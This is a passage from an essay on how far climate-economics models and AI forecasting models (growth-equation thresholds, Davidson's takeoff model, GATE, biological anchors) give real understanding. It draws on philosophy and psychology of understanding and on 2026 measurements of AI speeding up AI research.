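T is the warming in degrees Celsius, and L is the fraction of GDP left after the damage. If L(3) is 0.98, three degrees of warming costs 2% of GDP. The economist Martin Weitzman had suggested another function, L(T) = exp(−βT²), which allows for larger losses at high temperatures. Pindyck objected that no economic theory supports either function, and that no data exist for estimating π₁ and π₂, because nobody has observed an economy for decades after five degrees of warming.

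He wrote that most modellers chose values that made L(2) about 0.99 or 0.98, and L(3) or L(4) between 0.98 and 0.96. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had said that four degrees of warming might cost 1–5% of GDP. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

Pindyck's alternative, which replaces T² with T³, shows why the shape of the function matters. If π₁ is zero and π₂ is set in each version to give a 1% loss at two degrees, the losses at three degrees are still close, at about 2% for the squared version and 3% for the cubed one. At five degrees they are 6% and 14%, and at seven degrees they are 11% and 30%. This is another case of underdetermination, because evidence about mild warming can't settle which curve is right, and the curves differ most for the catastrophes that Pindyck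 thinks should drive policy.

He later wrote that the DICE function was "made up out of thin air", which is an exaggeration. A critical article from the Cato Institute explains that Nordhaus and his colleagues built it by adding up damage estimates for particular industries and regions. That gives it some basis for small amounts of warming, though not much for five or seven degrees.

Pindyck's second target was the discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today. In the simplest version it is:

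R = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less weight people give to welfare just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 2 for η, so with growth of 2% a year the discount rate is 5.5%. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review, set δ near zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, which gives about 2%. A century from now, $1,000 of damage counts for less than $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $138 at Stern's. Nordhaus's analysis implied a social cost of carbon of around $20 a ton or less, and Stern's more than $200.

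A separate problem with the models' temperature estimates is that a modest uncertainty about feedbacks becomes a large uncertainty about warming. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, equals λ₀/(1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is the strength of the feedbacks. If λ₀ were one degree, an f of 0.5 would give two degrees of warming, 0.8 would give five, and 0.9 would give ten.

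A modeller might treat each doubtful number as a probability distribution and run the model thousands of times, as the couple did with their spending. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that this doesn't help when nobody knows the right distributions, or even the right equations. He tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and they gave very different values for how much people should pay to avoid it.

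### How the US government used the figures

In 2006 the US highway safety agency set fuel economy standards for light trucks without counting any benefit from lower carbon emissions, because it considered the value too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 and zero. Five months later it used $2 for damage to the United States alone and $33 for damage to the whole world.

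*The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) describes how an interagency working group replaced these improvised figures in 2010. The group ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, on five scenarios for the economy, population and emissions. For each scenario it drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity, which made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates. Its central figure, the average at a 3% rate, was $21 a ton, and newer versions of the models raised this to $33 in 2013. The group had picked 3% as a middle value, without claiming that it was correct. In the 2013 results, lowering the rate from 5% to 3% nearly quadrupled the cost of a ton emitted in 2020.

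The Environmental Protection Agency used these figures in 2014 to estimate the benefits of its proposed limits on power plant emissions. The same year, a federal judge overturned a coal lease in a Colorado national forest because officials had left out the climate costs even though there was a method for estimating them. Two senators based a proposed carbon fee, starting at $42 a ton, on the group's central estimate.

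Metcalf and Stock defended the use of the models. They argued that agencies have to compare costs with benefits, and that an agency that refuses to choose a number has in effect chosen zero, which is certainly wrong. They accepted that the estimates would stay very uncertain, so they wanted the government to submit the social cost of carbon to outside review and update it regularly. They were more hopeful than Pindyck about damage functions, because researchers were starting to measure how heat affects things like health, crime and productivity at work. But they did not expect economists to agree on discount rates soon.

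Pindyck also answered an argument that AI forecasters now make, that experts carry models in their heads anyway and should write them down. He replied that the equations in a big model are already its maker's opinions, and that a large computer program makes them harder to see. He preferred to ask a range of experts about catastrophes directly. They might give a 20% chance of losing a tenth of GDP, a 10% chance of losing three tenths and a 5% chance of losing half. An economist could then work out the present value of avoiding those losses and divide it by the tons of emissions that people would have to cut. Pindyck admitted that this is also a model and still depends on the discount rate. Its advantage is that anyone can see where the guesses are. He still saw a case for cutting emissions, as a form of insurance.

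The two sides were closer on how useful the models were for understanding. Pindyck did not object to the early ones as "pedagogical devices" that showed how emissions, temperature and income might be connected. Huntington called the models "a glass half empty" for someone who needs a value for a very uncertain outcome, and possibly "half full" for someone who wants to learn how the system works. He said that Nordhaus and John Weyant, his 1982 co-author, accepted some of the limits of the estimates but thought the models' true value lay elsewhere.

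Calling this a plain case of switching purposes would be unfair, because the slogan was nearly thirty years older than the government's figure, and Metcalf and Stock defended the figure itself. Nordhaus is a harder case because he both published dollar estimates and defended the models for what people learn from them. Huntington himself points out that the working group, unlike many earlier comparisons of models, set out to produce one specific value. Anyone who wanted to defend $33 a ton therefore had to defend the damage function and the discount rate behind it, however much economists had learned from building the models.

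## Telling understanding from the feeling of understanding

Economists who defend a climate model for what people learn from it assume that people can tell when they have learned something. Psychologists have found that people are often bad at this, especially when they think they know how something works. Philosophers' accounts of understanding help in judging how much the psychologists' experiments matter for AI forecasts.

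A common view is that understanding something means grasping what depends on what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. People who understand something can answer "what if this were different?" The couple saving £500 a month for a flat understand their budget if they can work out that a pay cut of £100 a month would lengthen their wait from 60 months to 75. A friend who remembers only that the wait is "five years" couldn't work out the effect of the pay cut.

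Ylikoski (2009) concludes in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability and not an experience. People can show that they understand a thing by controlling or repairing it, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to someone else. Understanding comes in degrees, and someone who can correctly answer more varied questions about a thing understands it more deeply. It also covers some aspects of a thing and not others, so one person may understand a computer's software and another its hardware.

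### Whether a false model can give understanding

Nearly every model contains assumptions that its makers know to be false. A standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Yet a student can use the law to work out that halving the volume of air at the same temperature doubles its pressure, and this is very nearly right.

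The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks such falsehoods can give real understanding. She compares them to a paint sample that is slightly off jonquil yellow but still shows a customer what the colour is like. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon 2019) reports that she also thinks grasping a subject takes a certain kind of know-how. Henk de Regt also allows that a false theory can give scientists genuine understanding if they can use it successfully.

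Other philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig, hold that understanding requires at least the central claims to be true, so they need to explain how the ideal gas model can provide understanding when it sets the forces between molecules to zero. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, points to an explanation from Michael Strevens. On Strevens's view, the zero conveys the truth that those forces make no real difference to how pressure changes with volume. A student who takes it to mean that the forces can be ignored here avoids the false belief about molecules that would come from taking it literally.

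The two camps disagree less about particular cases than this suggests, because neither would trust the ideal gas law for steam that is about to condense. Steam cooled from 110°C to 90°C at ordinary pressure turns to water and takes up less than a thousandth of the space, whereas the law predicts that its volume will shrink by only about 5%. The law ignores the attraction between molecules, which matters a great deal at that temperature.

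A modeller who leaves something out has to show that the omission makes little difference to the question at hand, not just call it an idealisation. Chemists can show this for gases because they have measured them at many temperatures and pressures. Someone who models AI research and leaves out the time it takes to run experiments is making the same kind of simplification, but nobody has measured whether it still makes little difference once AIs do nearly all the research.

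If a model's untested simplification turns out to be harmless, philosophers disagree about whether the model's readers understood AI research all along. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks someone can come to understand a subject by luck. In his example, a reader's dyslexia happens to correct every error in a history book about the Comanche, and he thinks this reader could understand the history. Duncan Pritchard and others reply that understanding has to come from a reliable source. If Kvanvig is right, some readers of untested AI forecasts may already understand what is coming, but nobody can yet say which ones.

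### How something could happen and how it does happen

Philosophers of science distinguish an account of how something could happen from one of how it actually does. The usual example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which red and green turtles move if they dislike the mix around them, and some arithmetic shows why it works.

Suppose every turtle has eight neighbours and is content if at least three share its colour, even though the other five don't. If the colours are evenly mixed at random, a turtle's neighbours can be arranged in 256 equally likely ways, and in 37 of these two or fewer share its colour. About 14% of turtles will therefore try to move at the start. Another 22% have exactly three neighbours of their own colour and will try to move as soon as one of those three leaves, so each departure can set off others. If the turtles needed only one neighbour of their own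 colour, fewer than 1% would try to move at the start, and the neighbourhood would probably stay mixed.

Anyone who follows this can answer "what if" questions about the turtles. Such questions are harder to answer about a real city, where people may have mild preferences like the turtles' but landlords and mortgage lenders may also have kept two groups apart for decades. If the government bans the discrimination and enforces the ban, the result depends on what keeps the groups apart. The city will stay segregated if the cause is mild preferences, but it should slowly mix if the landlords and lenders were responsible. Both accounts fit the map of where people live today, and running the turtle model again won't show which is correct.

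The economist Robert Sugden asked in 2000 how anyone could learn about the real world from models like Schelling's. He argued that such a model describes a "credible world", an imaginary place that could be real as far as anyone knows. If mild preferences produce segregation in several credible worlds, that gives some reason to think they do so in real cities too, much as a pattern found in several towns gives some reason to expect it in another. But economists judge whether a world is credible largely by whether it feels plausible, and the psychologists' experiments cast doubt on that feeling.

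In 2009 Till Grüne-Yanoff took a narrower view. He thought people could learn from a minimal model, one that nobody has shown to resemble a particular real system, only if it changed their confidence that something was impossible or necessary. So someone who believed that segregation required strong prejudice can learn something from the turtles, but anyone else can learn much less. Roberto Fumagalli later doubted even this, because a result about turtles shows what is possible for people only if people resemble the turtles in the ways that matter. His objection would also apply to anyone who used a story such as AI 2027 to show that fast progress is possible, because the story can show this only if its steps are possible.

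### How people overrate what they understand

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on how well people judge their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

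Participants rated their understanding again during the study, and Ylikoski reports that the ratings fell sharply and many people were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. This matters for scenarios because a reader who knows the story can mistakenly feel that they also know what would drive the events in it.

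One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English encourages this confusion. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know which button to press, not hear about radio waves.

The basic result has held up, but its interpretation has become less clear. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the others. In the second, with 327 people, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything, and their ratings fell about half as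 much. The third, with 264 people, included topics as different as zippers, snow and trade with China, and ratings again fell even for topics people had not tried to explain.

Rozenblit and Keil's usual explanation for the drop in confidence is that people who try to describe a zipper discover particular gaps in their knowledge of zippers. That explanation is incomplete if the attempt also makes them less sure about an unrelated topic such as snow. They may just become more modest in general, and part of the drop seems to come from answering the same question twice. So a forecaster who feels humbler after writing out a model has probably gained something, but has not necessarily found the gap in their knowledge that matters for the forecast.

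People who become less confident that they understand a policy may not change their opinions about it. A 2013 study reported that asking people to explain how a policy would work made their political views more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated its experiments with groups of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the policies, but their positions were no less extreme. This gives some reason to doubt that making forecasters spell out their models will bring the two sides of the AI debate closer together.

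### Why detailed stories seem likely

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked some participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended that year. The longer story cannot be more likely, because it includes the suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the longer story and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

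They found the same pattern among 245 students in Canada. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Rating the more specific event as more likely is a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy.

A defender of scenarios could reasonably reply to these two results that each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the analysts who were asked only about diplomatic relations hadn't thought of Poland, and the longer story kept the others from overlooking a real danger.

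But people make the same mistake when they can compare the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 students a description of a woman called Linda that made her sound like an activist. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two statements on a scale.

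Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses the best-known objection to this research, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. This suggests that readers of AI scenarios can help themselves by imagining a thousand ways the next ten years might go, then counting how many contain a war over computer chips and how many contain a war over chips that began with a cyberattack. It is then fairly clear that the second number can't be larger. Asking for percentages may not be enough, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students about men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack.

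*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the lesson to futurists and asks readers to notice how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities could lead to serious errors.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an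 invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined outcome made much the same predictions as students who only imagined it, so ease of imagining seems to have mattered more than reasoning about causes.

According to Hirt and Markman, later research has consistently found that people who imagine or explain an outcome come to think it more likely. But Lane (2016) found that prompting children to imagine improbable and impossible things made no difference to whether they said those things could really happen. The children were judging what was possible, not what was likely, so this isn't a failed replication of Carroll. It does suggest, though, that imagining something doesn't sway every kind of judgment.

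Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in future events that they find familiar and can imagine easily and vividly. That could be because likely events are easier to picture. Carroll's experiments are better evidence that imagining an outcome strengthens belief in it, because he told the students which outcome to imagine. If his result carries over to long scenarios, the writers are probably most at risk, since they may spend months imagining one future in detail.

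### Who marks the answers

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is just a kind of confidence, which hindsight makes stronger. Galen presumably had this feeling when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and so did Ptolemy when he put the earth at the centre of the universe. Trout also thought the feeling could do harm, because people who have it often stop looking for an explanation.

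Ylikoski agrees that the feeling is unreliable, but thinks Trout relied too heavily on research into general overconfidence, which other psychologists have criticised. He prefers Keil's evidence, which is specifically about explanations. Unlike Trout, he wants to keep the notion of understanding. If understanding is an ability, other people can test for it by asking questions instead of relying on someone's report of how enlightened they feel. A forecaster who correctly answers a range of "what if" questions therefore gives readers far more evidence of understanding than one who says "building this model taught me a lot".

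In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton correctly chose six dice (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%), and he also explained his answer in words. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, point out that this explanation was wrong and would have led to wrong answers if Pepys had changed the problem slightly. They think precise models that predict well make the illusion of understanding worse, because scientists take good predictions as a sign that they know the causes.

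Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that formal models are good for exposing illusions, as is preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data. He and Shiffrin's group could both be right. People discovered Newton's mistake because he had written down his reasoning and they could work out the odds themselves. Writing down a model of AI likewise makes its mistakes easier to find, but only for people who are able to check it.

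In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, participants could compare their explanation of a zipper with an expert's. Ylikoski notes that scientists usually have no expert explanation to check theirs against. He adds that they can easily confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it is about, particularly if the theory was hard to learn. People show that they understand a theory by drawing the right conclusions from it. To show that they understand the phenomenon, they have to make correct predictions about it, intervene in it successfully, or correctly explain why it behaves as it does.

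Suppose a forecaster uses a model to work out what would happen to AI progress if a laboratory had twice as much computing power. Anyone with the code can run the model and check the answer, which tests whether the forecaster understands the model. To test whether the forecaster understands AI research, someone would have to compare the answer with what happens in a real laboratory. This is possible, although difficult, with today's laboratories, but no laboratory yet exists in which AIs do all the research. Other experts can say whether the answer seems right, but they may have learned from the same models, and their intuition is no more reliable than the forecaster's.

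## Conditional conclusions: what growth models of AI research can teach

Simple algebra is enough to work out what would have to be true for a laboratory staffed entirely by AIs to keep speeding up. The answer is a condition with no date attached, so it can't be wrong about the year. That probably makes it the best case for the understanding defence.

### One equation and its threshold

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, in the sense of how much work a company can get out of the chips it has. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many copies of the same AI on the same hardware. Let R stand for research effort. An equation from the economics of growth links the two:

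dA/dt = k·A^φ·R^λ

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. Economists usually assume λ is below 1, because people who join a field duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve 52% faster.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is positive, better software makes further improvement easier, but percentage growth can still slow down. For example, if φ is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, doubling the software level A raises the speed of improvement by 41%. Keeping the same percentage growth would require doubling that speed, so the growth rate falls by 29%. To keep the growth rate level, the company would have to raise its research effort by 78% each time A doubled.

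A company that relies on humans has to hire those extra researchers. If AIs do the research, better software supplies them, because the company can run more AIs on the same chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(φ + λ − 1)

Growth speeds up if φ + λ is more than 1 and slows down if it is less. The table keeps λ at 0.6 and sets the first doubling time to one year.

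| φ | φ + λ | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | Up 7% | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | None | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Down 7% | 22 months | 14 years |

It would be hard to tell early on which row a real laboratory was in, because after three doublings the top row is only about five months ahead of the bottom row. If the doublings in the top row kept getting shorter forever, software would become infinitely good after about 15 years. No real software can do that, so the equation must stop holding before then.

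Two people can agree about when AIs will take over research and still disagree about whether an explosion will follow, because one of them expects a higher φ + λ. The threshold also shows why two common arguments fail. The claim that AI which improves AI must lead to an explosion is false in the bottom row. The claim that progress must slow because ideas get harder to find is false in the top row, where a fixed amount of effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, but progress accelerates because the effort grows as well.

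The algebra can't show what φ + λ is for AI research, or whether one fixed pair of exponents describes AI research at all. A million copies of one AI might share blind spots, so λ could be much lower for them than for a million different people. φ could also drop once researchers have found the easy improvements.

### Estimating the exponents

Researchers can tell whether φ + λ is above the threshold of 1 without estimating φ and λ separately. If software and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, software's growth rate divided by research effort's equals λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 whenever φ + λ is above 1. Researchers can therefore check whether software has improved faster than research effort has grown.

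The answer depends on what counts as effort. Suppose software doubles every year while the number of researchers grows by 50% a year. The ratio is then about 1.7, well above the threshold. But AI researchers also use a lot of computing power for experiments. If effort is measured by computing power instead, and that triples every year, the ratio is about 0.6, below the threshold. The same improvement in software then supports opposite conclusions, which is another example of underdetermination.

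Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would advance if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. They think the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. For example, a laboratory could give some teams three times their usual computing power and others three times the staff, then compare what they achieve. The results would show how today's research responds to more computing power and staff, but not whether it would respond the same way to a million AIs.

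### When computing power runs short

The simple equation treats research effort as one thing. Suppose instead that it depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, so that R is proportional to the square root of their product. If a company can't get more chips, it needs four times as many AI researchers to double its effort. The condition for growth to speed up becomes φ + λ/2 > 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the left side is 0.8, so each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 13% instead of raising it by 7%.

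Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers a possible way around this problem. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments researchers can run at once, but better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A also halved that amount, the same chips could run twice as many experiments. Both parts of research effort would then rise with A, and the original threshold would apply again.

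This shifts the disagreement to how quickly the compute needed for useful experiments falls, which people can investigate now. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, it may fall fast. If the value of many ideas only becomes clear in models as large as the latest ones, a company might still be short of chips after several doublings.

Waiting time is a different kind of limit. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for design and coding and one for a training run. An AI that did the design and coding instantly would make the project ten times as fast, and a cleverer AI would make it no faster unless it also shortened the training run. Forethought accepts that training each new generation of AI could take months, but argues that better algorithms could shorten training runs. It concludes that these bottlenecks would slow progress without necessarily preventing a rapid acceleration.

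Some economists and forecasters expect many more bottlenecks than these. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there at the time, tried to find out why their forecasts differed by a factor of about three. They were forecasting when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was more than 30 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil said that technological progress might well depend on mathematics, but that mathematics was one input to a process with probably hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it wouldn't suddenly produce lots of new inventions. Erdil also admitted having been too pessimistic about how fast AI would improve at mathematics and how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

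### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) built the feedback loop into a much larger model. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, and "readily" meant that employers could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

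He treated the answer as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute, meaning computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, that developers would need to train the more capable AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The speed depends on three things that multiply together:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

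In the model, people invest in software research, chip research and bigger training runs. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the tasks in research and in the wider economy. Software and chips then improve faster and the economy grows faster, but the tasks AI can't yet do limit the speedup.

Davidson first ignored that help from AI. A rough calculation gave eight years, and a more careful version with additional bottlenecks gave 12. When he let AI automate part of the work, the 12 years fell to about five. He then replaced his best guesses with probability distributions and ran the model many times. The median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and another tenth over 12 years.

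A more useful lesson is that if general AI is easy to develop, the step from the weaker AI to the stronger one will probably be fast too. The gap between them can't be larger than the gap between today's AI and the stronger one, which is small if general AI is easy to develop. Also, if developers need little computation, the largest training run will still use only a small share of the world's chips when AI reaches the 20% mark. A company can then scale up quickly by taking a larger share, without waiting for new chip factories. A government therefore shouldn't count on a slow transition if AI arrives soon, and it can draw this conclusion without accepting any particular date.

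Readers could put their own numbers into an online version of Davidson's model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter post, set out lessons that he thought would hold even for people who rejected the framework. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared the model's forecast to Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still very steep.

The framework assumes that some very large amount of computation would have been enough to train general AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later research only reduces that amount. People who think AI still needs a fundamentally new idea will reject this assumption. Davidson himself pointed out that the model leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI and deploying it. He also described his guesses about the size of the gap as only weakly informed by evidence. This is a serious weakness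 because the number of years the model gives is roughly proportional to the gap, measured in factors of ten. At half a factor of ten per year, the rough calculation gives two years for a tenfold gap, eight years for a 10,000-fold gap and 16 years for a 100-million-fold gap.

He also used the model to forecast when general AI would arrive. The median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors report's, although he used the same estimates of how much computation training would need. He thought going from general AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, because general AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold when software was already doubling roughly once a year. In the simple equation with λ at 0.6, ten times the effort makes software improve four times as fast. Software would then double every three months at first, and whether the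 pace later rose or fell would depend on φ.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is closer to the integrated assessment models used in climate economics and is also called one. It combines a model of how computation produces better AI, a model of which tasks that AI can automate, and a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, which leaves more money to invest in chips and research, which leads to more automation. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates how much people would invest instead of using a figure chosen by the modeller. Adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive.

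Users can change *GATE*'s parameters and try out policies in an online sandbox. Epoch AI presents the model as a way to simulate many possible scenarios, and puts particular effort into explaining AI technology to economists and economics to people who work on AI. These modest aims can be tested. For example, an economist who has used the sandbox should be able to say how much a chip shortage would delay automation in the model, and why.

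It would be much harder to test whether the real economy would behave the same way. Robert Pindyck complained that climate economists had no data for choosing a damage function at five degrees of warming, and the same problem applies to the link between computation and automation. Nobody has observed an economy in which AI does half of all the work, so several curves could fit what has happened so far and then diverge. If a user moves every slider and always gets fast growth, the result doesn't depend on those sliders, but it might still depend on the shape of a curve that the sandbox doesn't let anyone change.

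### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work at leading AI companies, and people had started to measure whether this sped up progress. In October Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from end to end. AI was automating some of the work, but humans were still involved.

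The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to disagree. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. In the example above, a company has to raise its research effort by 78% with every doubling of its software just to keep growth steady. If AI supplies most of that increase, AI is a major cause of the progress even though progress hasn't sped up. Alternatively, things may have changed at Google between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu's wording may have been looser than the report's.

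METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation of internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the models' scores on an index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

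The figure is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

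Even a true doubling wouldn't show that φ + λ is above 1. Suppose the sum is 0.9, as in the bottom row of the table. If AI roughly triples a company's research effort, software will still improve about twice as fast as with humans alone. Growth can therefore speed up a lot while AIs are taking over the work, then start to slow once they have taken over all of it. To find out whether φ + λ is above 1, someone would have to separate the effect of handing more tasks to AI from the effect of better AI doing the same tasks.

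Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the argument about computing power, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026) regrets this redaction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that even people who had seen this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

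Mowshowitz concedes that the data on publicly released models fit a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no other change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Some well-informed people hadn't expected it. Mowshowitz cites the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

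These measurements also concern tasks with clear right answers, but a lot of AI research is harder to grade. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most tests of whether AI can do AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. It concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, though it calls this evidence early.

A more demanding test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as one that humans recently developed, and then measure how well the new method works. The model must never have seen the human method, because otherwise a good score would be weak evidence that the model could have invented such a method itself.

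A test like this would be evidence about the assumption that R rises in proportion to A, though it wouldn't estimate φ or λ. If an AI can't come up with good ideas, extra copies of it may add much less to research effort than their number suggests. They could still save human researchers a great deal of time on coding, which would fit with the acceleration at Anthropic.

Toner, Beers and colleagues found in *When AI Builds AI* that observers disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. Some see it as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers already use. If full automation is close, AI should keep taking over the tasks it still can't do, including those that need judgement. If AI is more like a better tool, some of those tasks should remain and take up more and more of researchers' time.

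Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks that go into research at a leading AI company and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AIs automate it. The average rating could be misleading, because a company that has fully automated 55 tasks may still be limited by how fast it can do the other five. Repeating the ratings every few months to see whether the lowest ones rise would be more informative.

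## Bounding a date instead of naming it: the biological anchors report

The 2020 biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a median date of about 2052 for transformative AI. A date can turn out to be too early or too late, unlike the growth condition φ + λ > 1. Some of the report's defenders say its real use is to bound the date, by showing when the arrival of transformative AI would be surprisingly early or late. Enough time has passed to compare some of its assumptions with what happened.

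### From a brain to a date

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train an AI to do what a human brain does. Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

Cotra began with a colleague's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The middle of that range comes from multiplying about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between brain cells, by roughly one signal per second and one operation per signal. She assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient than nature, so it would need 10¹⁶ operations a second to match a brain.

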